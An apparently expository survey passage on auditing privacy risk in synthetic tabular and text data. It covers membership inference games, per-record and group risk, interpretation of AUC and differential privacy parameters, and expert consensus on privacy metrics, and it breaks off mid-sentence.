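In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) had already sorted membership games by what stays fixed between runs.

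| Fixed | Changes between runs | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Person, dataset and seed | The generator in general |
| Dataset and trained generator | Person | One trained generator, averaged over people |
| Person | Dataset and seed | One person, averaged over datasets (traditional game) |
| Person and dataset | Seed | One person in one dataset (model-seeded game) |

Auditors had used the last type to test differential privacy guarantees, assuming an attacker who knows every record except the target's. Krčo and colleagues use it with weaker, more realistic attackers.

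The model-seeded game still averages over seeds. For example, CTGAN reproduced the birthplace of the person from Holland in 92% of the tables, so a data owner who released one of the other 8% would expose that person less than the AUC indicates. An assessor can't remove this last average, because with the person, dataset and seed all fixed, the attack would be either right or wrong.

### What the traditional game misses

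Krčo and colleagues played both games with training sets of 1,000 records, using 1,000 runs per target and an attack based on shadow models. They counted a person as high-risk if the AUC exceeded 0.8 in the model-seeded game, then checked how many of these people had an AUC of 0.8 or less in the traditional game.

| Dataset | Generator | High-risk records missed | Typical difference in AUC (root mean square) |
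|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Synthpop | 94% | 0.07 |
| Adult | Bayesian network | 73% | 0.05 |
| British census | Synthpop | 94% | 0.11 |
| British census | Bayesian network | 75% | 0.04 |

For Adult with Synthpop, the AUCs from the traditional and model-seeded games differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records and by up to 0.26. They can differ because a record's AUC in the model-seeded game depends on the dataset containing it. One record had an AUC of 0.62 in the traditional game, but when the researchers played the model-seeded game on 15 different datasets containing it, its AUC ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

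The figure of 94% reflects errors about the records at highest risk, not about nearly everyone. In the first version of the paper, Guépin, Krčo and colleagues (2024) give results for 500 random records from Adult. The mean AUC was 0.60 in both games, but the standard deviation was 0.092 in the model-seeded game and 0.060 in the traditional one. If the AUCs were normally distributed, about 15 records in 1,000 would exceed 0.8 in the model-seeded game and fewer than one in the traditional game. The traditional game averages over datasets, which pulls extreme risks towards the middle, so a strict threshold will miss almost all of the high-risk records.

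The two sets of AUCs had a correlation of 0.65 across all 1,000 records. An assessor could therefore use the traditional game to rank people roughly by risk, but not to conclude that nobody is at high risk. Lowering the threshold helps only partly, since the traditional game still missed more than 20% of the records with AUCs above 0.6 in every combination.

The gap between the two games' results shrinks as datasets grow, partly because the attack gets weaker. In a test on 20 records from Adult, Krčo and colleagues increased the training set from 200 records to 10,000, and the results still differed noticeably at the largest size. The hospital's 9,000 patients are within this range.

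A person's risk also depends on what the attacker knows. Attacks on the same 500 records had a mean AUC of 0.79 in the model-seeded game when the attacker knew the entire training set except whether the target was in it. In the traditional game, a comparably informed attacker reached 0.64. Few outsiders would know that much, but the result shows that a risk profile based on a weaker attacker isn't an upper limit.

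### Showing one person the result

PrivEval is a tool that shows results for a single person without rerunning the generator. Trudslev, Lissandrini and colleagues (2025) designed it for data owners and for people such as doctors and lawyers who have to judge a release but aren't privacy experts. The user supplies the real and synthetic tables and says which column is sensitive. The tool then calculates 17 privacy metrics, each on a scale from 0 (complete privacy) to 1 (no privacy).

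For each metric, PrivEval shows one value for a chosen person's record and another for the whole dataset, with an explanation that uses examples from the data. It also labels the result "shareable", "unshareable" or "conflicts". The "conflicts" label means that the data owner should look more closely at particular records. A separate check warns the user if the data violate a metric's assumptions, for instance because the metric can't handle continuous columns. The tool compares each real record with its three nearest synthetic neighbours to find people whom the synthetic table might single out.

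In the demonstration, visitors answer harmless questions, such as how often they have been to Italy, and receive a matching record in a dataset of 1,500 people. They can then compare synthetic tables made with values of ε from 0.02 to 5. A visitor with unusual answers may find that an attacker could easily tell that their record is in the dataset, although the risk for everyone else is low.

This makes it easy to understand how a personal risk differs from an average, but the personal values are weaker evidence than a per-person AUC. PrivEval uses no holdout set, so it can't separate leaks from coincidences, and some of its metrics, including DCR, are distance scores. Trudslev and colleagues present a demonstration and do not test whether the people with the worst values are the ones an attack would detect. The hospital should keep the results internal, as it should any score calculated from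 real records.

### Groups instead of individuals

Rerunning the generator for every person usually takes too much computation, so several researchers have measured risk for groups instead. *Who Bears Privacy Risk?* (LoStracco, Skorburg and Zhang, 2026) examines which groups are most exposed in synthetic tables. Tapre (2026) writes in a summary of the paper, in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, that the most exposed groups change with the generator and that measures for the whole table do not reveal this.

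*Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) also found that risk depends on the generator. It compares how accurately an attacker can reconstruct the data of people inside and outside the training set. For people outside it, the attack was about equally accurate with Synthpop (72%) and TabDDPM (74%). Including a person in the training set raised the accuracy by 13.5 points with TabDDPM, about eight times as much as with Synthpop, because TabDDPM memorised atypical people. Synthpop's small average increase doesn't make it safe for everyone, since Krčo and colleagues found individuals with AUCs above 0.8 for that generator.

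In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) define a membership game for synthetic text that targets a chosen group of records, such as the most unusual texts, those with rare labels or a random sample. Each training set contains either one record from the group or none, and the attacker has to tell which. The researchers tested three generators on medical, financial and legal texts, with and without differential privacy.

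The clearest result comes from a test on European legal documents that pooled unusual and random records so that both were compared with the same non-members. Without differential privacy, the attack found 50% of the unusual records at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 12% of the random ones. The two AUCs differed by only 0.07, which could be due to chance, so an assessor who looked only at the AUC might have missed the difference in risk.

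Differential privacy greatly reduced the leak, but Sun and colleagues argue that it protects high-risk records less than others. In a second combined pool, which used posts about drug side effects and ε = 4, the AUC was 0.13 higher for unusual records than for random ones (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). This supports the claim for one dataset and generator, though the researchers chose that case because an earlier test had shown a gap.

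They also report that, under differential privacy, a tenth of the records accounts for about 40% of the remaining leak. They calculate this by taking each record's average attack score when it was in the training data, subtracting its average when it wasn't, and adding up the positive differences. They compare the 40% with the 10% expected if every record leaked equally.

However, random noise alone would produce almost the same figure. If no record leaked and the differences were normally distributed around zero, the top tenth would still account for about 40% of the positive total. Noise is a serious concern because only about half of the 100 runs per setting included a target, and the pools typically had about 60 records. A typical record was therefore in the training data about once. Sun and colleagues call the evidence for greater concentration under differential privacy suggestive rather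 than conclusive.

The same problem affects their search for warning signs. They tested whether text length, unusualness, near-duplicates, rare phrases or the density of names and numbers could predict which records leaked. None of the 210 tests within individual pools was significant after correction. But with such small pools, only correlations of at least 0.33 to 0.50 could have been significant, and noisy scores would make any real relationship look weaker. The results support auditing each release instead of relying on a fixed list of vulnerable records, but they don't show that leaks are impossible to predict.

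### How small a group can be

Tapre, whose company is developing a synthetic data product, tried to build an automatic check that attacks each group separately and blocks the release if any group leaks too much. He defines the leak as

u = (true positive rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate),

and allows a leak of up to, for example, t = 5%. The false positive rate is 1%.

Each group needs its own check because the leak for the whole table is the size-weighted average of the groups' leaks. If a rare disease affects 3% of the hospital's patients and the release exposes all of them, the overall leak is only 3% and the table passes. Tapre confirmed this on bank marketing and diabetes data by releasing every training record from a class that made up 3% of the training set. A distance attack found all 741 exposed bank customers and all 1,678 exposed hospital records, yet the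 overall distance check passed at a 5% tolerance on all five data splits reserved for the final test.

In his tests on the bank data, ordinary generators, including CTGAN and TVAE, did not leak above the 5% tolerance, but a common way of balancing a dataset did. This method combines real records from the majority class with rare-class records made by blending pairs of real ones. With it, the attack found 15–19% of the rare class, though the data passed the overall check every time.

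Separate checks on smaller groups give noisier results. The AUC of a useless attack has a standard error of 0.013 with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, but 0.13 with ten of each, so an AUC of 0.7 in the smaller sample could easily be luck. Dividing the same patients into smaller groups also increases the number of tests, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm.

Tapre calculates two minimum group sizes, the first of which is for detecting a leak. If a group leaks exactly 5%, the attack flags each member with a probability of 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.95%. The chance of flagging nobody in a group of n is 0.9405ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 49 members. In a smaller group, an attack with no hits is weak evidence of safety.

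The second minimum is the group size needed to clear a harmless group. The check passes a group only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the true positive rate is no more than 5.95%. For a group of 30 patients, that limit is 9.5% even if the attack flags none of them, so the group can never pass. A harmless group needs at least 152 members to pass 95% of the time, and the assessor also needs 100 non-members to set the threshold.

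| Leak allowed | Members needed to detect a leak at the limit | Members needed to clear a harmless group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 566 |
| 3% | 74 | 296 |
| 5% | 49 | 152 |

Checking for attribute inference requires far larger groups, because an attacker often guesses correctly without any leak. When the attacker guessed correctly for 38% of people outside the training set, Tapre estimates that a check with a 5% tolerance would need about 5,300 training records and as many controls. No rare disease in the hospital's data would have that many patients.

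All three versions of his check rejected harmless data. The first failed a clean table in all nine trials. The second left between 6 and 14 group tests unresolved on every split, and the third rejected clean tables on all five new splits. The third failed partly because it included a data quality requirement that a clean table of that size could not meet, but the privacy and copying checks alone would have passed only two of the five tables at a tolerance of 5%. The third version applied at least 52 tests to each table. If each test independently passed clean data 95% of the time, a clean table would pass all 52 only 7% of the time.

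The model-seeded game can measure one person's risk without meeting the minimum group sizes, because it observes that person repeatedly instead of observing many people once each. The hospital could apply it to 100 random patients and to others chosen by their Achilles scores. All targets can share the same 500 runs on the real training set, but each person needs another 500 runs without their record, so the random sample would take 50,500 runs. If 20 of the 100 random patients turned out to be exposed, the hospital could estimate that about 20% of its training patients were, with a margin of about 8 percentage points. This number of runs is feasible for a generator that takes seconds each time, but not for a language model that takes hours to fine-tune.

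## What the scores mean and how they can be explained

Suppose the hospital has measured its synthetic table in all these ways, and the man with four heart attacks asks whether the release puts him at risk. Few of the results would directly measure his risk. Most describe a whole table, an average patient or the strength of some evidence, and these are easy to confuse.

### The question behind each number

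| Number | Question it answers | What it tells one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score (DCR) | Are synthetic rows closer to training records than holdout records are? | Nothing |
| AUC | How often does the attack rank a random member above a random non-member? | Nothing, unless it comes from repeated runs with and without that patient |
| True positive rate at a low false positive rate | What share of members can the attack find while rarely being wrong? | How much to believe the attack if it flags him |
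| Control-corrected risk (Anonymeter's R) | Of the guesses that general knowledge gets wrong, what share does the attack get right? | Only the average for people in the training set |
| Lower bound on ε | Which privacy guarantees does the evidence rule out? | That someone is exposed, but not who |
| p-value | How often would chance alone produce a result this extreme? | Nothing |

The p-value is probably the easiest score to misread. A p-value of 0.01 means that if the generator had learned nothing, an excess of training matches this large would occur at most once in 100 audits. It doesn't mean the release has a 1% chance of being safe, and it doesn't measure the size of the leak.

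The AUC has the opposite problem: it measures the size of an effect but not the strength of the evidence. Amin and colleagues warn that a high AUC from a small sample may not be significant, while a modest one from a large sample can be. For example, an AUC of 0.505 from 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members would be almost four standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although an attack that weak would be useless against most people.

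### From a score to an attacker's confidence

An attack with an unimpressive AUC can still identify some people with near certainty. MT-MIA, which compares whole user histories, had an AUC of 0.64 against the generator RelDiff on the Californian household data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 17% of the members. The best single-table attack had a higher AUC, 0.67, but found only 1% of members at that rate.

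If member and non-member scores had followed normal distributions with the same spread, an attack with an AUC of 0.64 would have found about 0.5% of members at that false positive rate. MT-MIA found about 35 times as many because its evidence was concentrated in a few households. An assessor who compared the two attacks by AUC would have chosen the other one, which identifies almost no members with confidence.

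A household that the attack flags wants to know how likely the attack is to be right. That depends on the base rate p, the share of candidates who are members:

confidence = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Imagine 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members. The attack flags 170 of the members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so 63% of the flagged candidates are members. If half of the 100,000 were members, it would flag 8,500 members and 50 non-members, and its confidence would be 99%.

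These figures are based on the measured false positive rate, but the test had only 1,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.1% means one false positive. With no false positives among 1,000 non-members, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. With one, it could be almost 0.5%. Ward and colleagues ran the experiment three times with the same split between training and holdout households, so the repetitions added no new non-members.

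| Members found | False positive rate | Confidence if 50% are members | Confidence if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.1%, as measured | 99% | 63% |
| 17% | 0.47%, upper limit | 97% | 27% |
| 15% | 0%, as measured | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 0.3%, upper limit | 98% | 34% |

The sampling error hardly matters when half of the candidates are members, but when only 1% are, it determines whether an attacker is usually right or usually wrong.

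### Choosing the base rate

Most studies test equal numbers of members and non-members, which is useful for comparing attacks, but an attacker seldom faces even odds. The hospital trained its generator on 9,000 of its 12,000 patients. Before looking at the synthetic table, anyone who knows that the man was a patient there can assume a 75% chance that he is in the training set. Someone who knows only that he lives in a city of 900,000 people can assume a 1% chance.

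The two attackers also learn different things. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, illustrate this with a simulation based on figures for young people in Ottawa. They trained generators on 1,000 of the 2,172 who had HIV, then simulated attacks on two groups of targets. A target drawn from the young people with HIV has a 46% chance of being in the training data, compared with 0.3% for one drawn from all 322,835 young people in the city. The attack's precision, the share of targets it labelled as being in the training data that really were, could be much lower for the second group.

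If everyone in the training data has HIV, so does everyone in a random holdout set. A membership test that compares the two groups therefore assumes that the attacker already knows the diagnosis, and it measures only whether they can learn who was in the sample. Researchers often justify membership tests by the risk that an attacker could discover a diagnosis, but this test doesn't measure that risk. Pilgram and colleagues say such tests fit a case like a vaccine trial, where an opponent of vaccination wants to know which members of the public took part.

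An assessor who wants to know whether the release reveals a diagnosis therefore needs non-members from the general population. Changing only p in the formula isn't enough, because the false positive rate measured on other patients may be wrong for healthy people, whose records could look quite different from the synthetic ones.

### At most and at least

Differential privacy also limits the attacker's confidence, by the formula used in the match tests. If a guarantee of ε covers all of a patient's data and δ = 0, an attacker who starts with a belief of p that the patient is in the training set can end with a belief of at most

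p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)).

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |

A guarantee of ε = 1 is easy to explain to a patient whom an attacker initially gives a 1% chance of being in the data. Whatever the hospital publishes, the attacker's estimate can rise to 2.7% at most. At ε = 5, it could rise above 50%.

An audit also produces an ε, but as Haney and colleagues explain, it shows that the risk is at least a certain amount, whereas differential privacy shows that the risk is at most a certain amount. If a vendor guarantees ε = 5, no attacker can go from 1% to more than 60%. If an audit reports that ε is at least 5, no guarantee stronger than ε = 5 can hold, and the true risk may be much worse.

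Mistaking a lower bound for a guarantee is most dangerous when the bound is small. The rare identifiers in the synthetic Finance documents gave a lower bound of 0.36. This shows only that the audit couldn't rule out a generator safe enough to keep an attacker who starts at 1% confidence from getting past 1.4%. It doesn't guarantee that the generator is that safe. When the auditors scored each document by its rare strings, the same output gave a lower bound of 3.24.

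Haney and colleagues consider ambiguity the main difficulty with empirical scores. A score of "low privacy risk" may mean that the generator is safe or that the measurement was poor, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Only comparing an audit's result with a formal guarantee can be conclusive. If the lower bound from a valid audit exceeds the guaranteed upper bound, the guarantee is almost certainly false.

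### Six requirements for a good measure

Haney and colleagues list six requirements for an empirical privacy measure. In their view, a traditional audit, which runs the generator many times with and without a target record, meets all of them except performance. The table below also applies the requirements to the other families of measures.

| Requirement | Distance scores | Attacks on the released data | Many runs per target | One run with canaries | Match tests with a holdout set |
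|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: it measures the success of a clearly defined attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness: it is hard to game and covers many kinds of attack | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Specificity: it can measure risk for average people, groups and outliers | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Controllable uncertainty: the assessor can measure the error and reduce it | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
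| Comparability: it converts to the same unit as a formal guarantee | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance: it runs in a reasonable time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Distance scores do well only on performance. They are easy to game, as Ganev and De Cristofaro showed with hand-made tables that passed the tests while exposing every outlier.

Haney and colleagues prefer the one-run audit with canaries, though they revised their article after learning of Keinan and colleagues' work on the leaks that such an audit can miss. An assessor using canaries can choose whom to target, while one using a holdout set can test only the people who happen to be in the data and can reduce the error only by holding back more of them.

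Haney and colleagues found this restriction fairly severe. When they could not plant canaries, most of their successful attacks exploited behaviour specific to one generator. Later studies had more success with general attacks. Amin and colleagues found clear leaks of personal details using a holdout set, and MT-MIA found households without using any information about the generator. The holdout approach may therefore be more useful than Haney and colleagues' results suggest, at least for text and linked tables.

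The "Yes" for the robustness of repeated runs also needs a qualification because the assessor must think of a good attack, even though the framework accepts any attack. Haney and colleagues expect a skilled person working by hand to do better than even a well-designed automatic suite.

### A score or a phone number

An audit can also produce examples of what leaked. Amin and colleagues call these witnesses and argue that they let decision-makers reason about a release more concretely than a score does. The hospital can't work out what to fix from an AUC of 0.63, but if the audit finds patients' phone numbers in the synthetic letters, it can remove phone numbers from the real letters and train the generator again.

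A witness is also much easier to explain to the patient, but it can be misleading without a control group. In the synthetic Finance documents, about 271 of the 492 training matches were probably coincidences. If the auditors had shown one of the 492 to a board of directors, the chance that it was a real leak would have been about 45%.

Some leaks are not revealed by any single synthetic record. The planted film reviews, for example, showed up mainly as small changes in the frequency of word pairs, and no single sentence would have alarmed a reader. In a table, the evidence may likewise be a few extra rows in one region, none of which copies a real person's record.

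An assessor should therefore report both. Amin and colleagues add that a test that finds no leak is more informative if it also finds few witnesses, provided the search covered the kinds of detail the assessor was worried about. Witnesses need careful handling because a list of confirmed leaks contains real people's private details.

### What thirteen experts agreed on

Pilgram and colleagues tried to settle which measures to use by asking experts. They identified 20 people, mainly through the editorial board of a privacy journal and the committees of a conference on statistical databases, and 13 agreed to take part. The coordinators drafted a critical review of existing measures, and the panel and staff from six regulators commented on it. The coordinators then turned the review's conclusions into 11 statements.

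In a procedure called a Delphi study, the panel rated each statement anonymously from 1 to 5 in three rounds, seeing the group's ratings after each round. The whole process lasted from February to November 2024. The coordinators stopped when the ratings no longer changed significantly, whether or not the panelists agreed with one another. By then, the panel agreed with ten statements and was collectively uncertain about one.

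The panel recommended against using stand-alone similarity scores, such as DCR, to report privacy. Closeness to a real record matters only if someone could identify the person and learn something from the match. For example, a synthetic row identical to the record of a 30-year-old woman who gave birth may fit hundreds of patients. The published version, *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025), says that these scores "lack precise interpretation and should be avoided". The recommendation does not rule out using distances inside a membership attack.

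The panel favoured measures of membership and attribute disclosure, with several conditions:

- The assessor should test every record and not just a group selected as vulnerable. The survey by Yao and colleagues supports this, since their list of 100 outliers missed at least half of the exposed records.
- To evaluate a generator rather than one release, the assessor should report the average and the variation over several synthetic datasets.
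- For attribute inference, the assessor should compare people in the training data with people outside it, and also report the absolute accuracy. If an attacker guesses the number of heart attacks correctly for 30% of training patients and 25% of others, the data have leaked something, but the attacker is still wrong about most people.
- The attack should use the facts that an outsider might know, and the data owner should decide which those are.

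The last condition rests partly on an experiment with ten health datasets. Pilgram and colleagues tried every subset of 20 columns, more than a million per dataset, and called a person a member if a synthetic row matched on the chosen columns. The attack's average success fell as they added columns, and its best result dropped sharply when they used all 20. Giving the attacker every column is therefore not always the worst case. But the drop may be due more to exact matching than to the attacker's knowledge, because one wrong value prevents a match. It would affect an attack based on distance less. Two of the 13 experts disagreed with the statement, partly because deciding what an outsider might know is subjective.

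### When the recommended score hides a leak

The panel also wanted membership scores to account for the base rate. Many studies report F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of members found). Because calling everyone a member already scores 0.67 when half of the candidates are members, Pilgram and colleagues rescale it:

F_rel = (F − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive),

where F_naive is the score of an attacker who only guesses. An F1 of 0.70 then becomes an F_rel of 0.10.

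The correction is sensible, but F1 can hide exactly the kind of leak that matters most. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack on RelDiff has a precision of 99% and a recall of 17%, which gives an F1 of 0.29. Its F_rel is about −1.1, so the measure rates it as far worse than calling everyone a member. Pilgram and colleagues do let the assessor change the balance between precision and recall, using a weight β:

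F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 0.1, which strongly favours precision, F_rel for the same attack is 0.90. The choice of β can therefore make the same attack look harmless or alarming. Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate avoids this problem because it keeps the two kinds of error separate.

The panel was uncertain about only one statement, which proposed an F_rel of 0.2 as a starting point for deciding what is acceptable. Several earlier authors had used that value. Some experts objected that it had too little evidence behind it, and others that people would rely on any fixed value without considering how sensitive the data were. Another objection, based on the RelDiff example, is that 0.2 means little unless everyone uses the same weight.

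The study is a useful record of expert opinion, but agreement among 13 technical specialists is weaker evidence than an experiment. The panel included no patients or ethics committee members, even though questions such as how much risk is acceptable are not purely technical.

### Can a larger ε be interpreted?

The panel's last recommendation was that ε is not an adequate way to report disclosure risk unless it is close to zero. Data owners should test differentially private synthetic data with the same attacks as any other synthetic data. Two of the experts were uncertain about the recommendation, mainly because they would have preferred "small" to "close to zero". Pilgram and colleagues point out that researchers have called ε values of 0.1, 1, 4 and anything below 10 small or acceptable, and that the values used in real applications range from 0.1 to more than 18.

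Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, argue that larger values can be meaningful if the analysis is precise enough. Jean Louis Raisaro, a member of Pilgram and colleagues' panel, is a co-author of this paper too. They start from a curve f, where f(α) is the smallest share of members that any attack must miss at a false positive rate of α. For an attacker who already knows every record except the target's, they prove that

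success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The baseline is the chance of guessing correctly without the release. The same formula applies to singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction. For example, if an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding by guesswork, its success rate with the release can't exceed the share of members that the best membership attack identifies at a 5% false positive rate.

The main example is the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has a guarantee of ε = 10.6. A standard calculation from ε puts the upper limit on the rise in an attacker's success at more than 99 percentage points. For the same data, an older, more detailed method lowers this limit to 73 points, and the new formula lowers it to 52.

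An increase of 52 points is still large, but it is the worst case over all baselines. If the curve has the shape that Gaussian noise produces, this worst case occurs when an attacker's success rate rises from 24% to 76%. Under the same curve, an attacker guessing one of 10,000 equally likely values would succeed at most about 1% of the time.

For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues calculate an increase in accuracy of less than 0.001 points. Someone who always guesses "no disease" is already right 99.99% of the time, so even a perfect attack could add only 0.01 points. A change in average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the few people who have the disease. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that a data owner could make a risk look small by choosing a baseline that is too low.

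Kulynych and colleagues trained a text classifier so that an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record would rise by at most 15 points. The better analysis allowed them to add less noise at the same level of risk, which increased the classifier's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

One value of ε usually isn't enough for this calculation. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. The full curve shows that no attack can find more than 61% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, whereas ε and δ alone only guarantee a limit of 99.95%. Values of ε are also comparable only when δ is the same. A realistic system with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

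They propose reporting a different number, μ. It says that detecting one record in the output is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single value came from, when the curves are μ standard deviations apart. This translates directly into a limit on the AUC of any attack:

AUC ≤ Φ(μ / √2).

For the classifier in the example, μ is about 1.6 and the AUC can't exceed about 0.87. Gomez and colleagues show that μ describes both DP-SGD and the census algorithm almost perfectly, but some simpler methods less well.

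The panel and these researchers disagree less than it seems, since both reject ε alone as a description of risk. But the more precise translation requires the curve, which only someone who knows how the generator adds noise can calculate. A hospital that buys a sealed product has to get the curve or μ from the vendor. The translation is also valid only if the program works as described, and the two generators that Stadler and colleagues broke did not. So the panel's advice to run attacks anyway still applies.

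The actual exposure may also not be proportional to ε. *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* attacked six differentially private generators and found that raising ε from about 10 to 1,000 exposed little more. Above 10, the generator's ability to represent the data limited the attack more than the noise did.

### Whether people understand the numbers

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested how to explain ε to people whose data an organisation wants to use. They asked 963 American adults to imagine giving a negative answer in a workplace survey about their manager, who might retaliate. The company would publish the number of negative answers with random noise added, and the manager would know that everybody else had answered positively. The researchers converted ε into the number of possible reports, out of 100, that would lead the manager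 to believe the employee had answered negatively.

| ε | If the employee does not take part | If the employee takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 39 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| 2 | 18 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| 4 | 7 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

These figures are lower than the limits on an attacker's belief. At ε = 4, a manager who starts out 50% sure could become 98% sure after the most revealing report, but reaches the right conclusion in only 93 of 100 reports. The 98% describes the worst outcome and the 93 in 100 is an average over outcomes, so anyone explaining the scores should make clear which they are using.

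Participants who saw the odds, as text or with icons, answered questions about the risk more accurately than those who saw ten sample reports (five for each choice), which seemed to confuse people. Those who saw the odds were also more likely to feel they had enough information than those who read an explanation without ε. None of the explanations made participants feel much more confident that they understood the protection, so feeling informed may not be a reliable sign of understanding.

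People were more willing to share their data when the explanation included information about ε, and less willing as the protection got weaker. However, *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* (Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich, 2024) cites other surveys in which explanations had little effect on willingness to share.

Two other papers examine how people choose an acceptable risk. *To share or not to share* (2023) studies the risk laypeople would accept when giving sensitive text to a differentially private system, and also expresses the risk as frequencies. In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023), participants chose ε after seeing how the risk varied between individuals. Some chose fairly high values, between 3.5 and 4.5, and the paper suggests they may have been satisfied as long as most people were protected. If so, showing decision-makers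 a risk profile won't necessarily make them protect the outliers.

Professionals also find ε difficult. Rosenblatt and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work with data, most of whom did not use differentially private synthetic data and would consider it only as a last resort. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 11 specialists in differential privacy could not agree on how to choose ε.

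All of these studies concern differential privacy. No published study seems to have tested whether data owners or the public understand the results of attacks, such as an AUC, a true positive rate at a low false positive rate or a lower bound on ε. Rosenblatt and colleagues compare nine earlier surveys and interview studies, and none of them covers this.

Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend giving frequencies with the same denominator, so the result of the attack on RelDiff might be explained this way: "Of 1,000 households in the data, the attack picks out 170. Of 1,000 similar households that are not in the data, it picks out 1." It is an open question whether people would understand this better than an AUC of 0.64, and they would still need to know how likely they were to be in the data to begin with.

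## When a measurement can support a claim of anonymity

A hospital makes a much stronger claim when it calls its synthetic table anonymous than when it reports that an attack had a low AUC. European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the hospital could give the table to anyone, and patients would have no legal right to have anything in it corrected or deleted. A measurement can support a claim of anonymity only if it would have revealed a serious leak had there been one, and the simulated attacker was at least as capable as the people who will receive the data.

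### Planting leaks of known size

An assessor can test a privacy measure by deliberately adding a leak to the data and checking whether the measure changes. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues did this for measures that need only the released data, using the Adult dataset, Texas hospital records and the 1940 US census. In their simplest test, the "synthetic" table consisted of real records from outside the training and control sets, plus a share of the training set. They raised that share from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

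The table shows the range of scores across the three datasets. A score of 0 should mean no risk, and 1 a complete leak.

| Measure | No training records copied | All training records copied |
|---|---|---|
| DCR | 0.00 to 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Singling out (Anonymeter) | 0.01 to 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Linkability (Anonymeter) | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| Inference from the nearest row (Anonymeter) | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
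| Inference by machine learning | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.97 |
| DOMIAS | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.54 |

The failure of one sophisticated attack is poor evidence that a synthetic table is safe. DOMIAS, an attack that compares synthetic and reference densities, scored only 0.03 on the Texas data when the synthetic table contained every training patient's record. A search for exact matches would have found them all. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues suggest that the density estimate was too crude, or that members and non-members were in the same dense regions.

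The nearest-row inference attack, by contrast, produced a risk score of 8–22% when nothing had leaked, although a comparison with a control group should have brought the score close to zero. A score of 0.1 on that measure therefore doesn't show that a table leaks.

The experiment reveals little about small leaks, because the smallest one planted was a fifth of the training set, or 4,000 patients in the Texas data. A hospital would want to know whether its measure could detect a leak of 50 patients. The DCR test would probably miss 50 exact copies in a table of 9,000 rows, because it uses only roughly the 450th smallest distance. For any measure, the assessor can find the smallest detectable leak by adding more and more training records to a copy of the table until the measure detects the leak.

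Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also retrained two generators until their error on validation data was up to twice the best value. For RealTabFormer, the DCR score rose to about 0.5 on all three datasets. For Synthpop on the Texas data, the scores for DCR, singling out and linkability stayed near zero. Nobody knows how much an overfitted generator should leak, so this could mean that Synthpop didn't leak or that all three measures missed the leak. In a third test, varying ε from 1 to 100 barely changed the scores, but the two differentially private generators made such unrealistic data that the result is hard to interpret.

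They found that the measures were strongly correlated and concluded that the choice between them might depend on robustness and speed, which favours distance scores. But these measures mostly detect closeness, and none of the planted leaks resembled the one that exposed the person from Holland, which involved no close match.

### Attacks built for one kind of generator

An attacker who knows the generator's method can work out where to look for a leak, while someone using a generic attack has to guess what form the leak will take.

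Many generators for tables work from marginals, which are counts for small groups of columns, such as the number of patients with each combination of age and diagnosis. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (2024) describes MAMA-MIA, an attack that predicts which marginals the generator used and measures only those. It was more accurate and efficient than other leading attacks on such generators. The hospital's table has five columns, so it has ten pairs of columns. If the generator used only four of those pairs, the other six would contain little direct evidence about whether the man with four heart attacks was in the training set. A generic attack that weights all ten equally would mix noise from those six into the evidence.

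*Neighborhood Watch* examines three generators that build each synthetic row from a real "seed" record and its k nearest neighbours. SMOTE picks a random point between the seed and one neighbour. Avatar takes a randomly weighted average of the neighbours in a space with fewer dimensions. Simulant copies each column, or group of correlated columns, from a random neighbour and adds noise.

Avatar's creators measured privacy partly by the hidden rate, the share of people whose nearest synthetic row is not the one made from their own record. With k = 10, this was 87–98% on the three datasets in the study, which suggests that an attacker could rarely match a row to its seed. The researchers built a better attack for this kind of generator:

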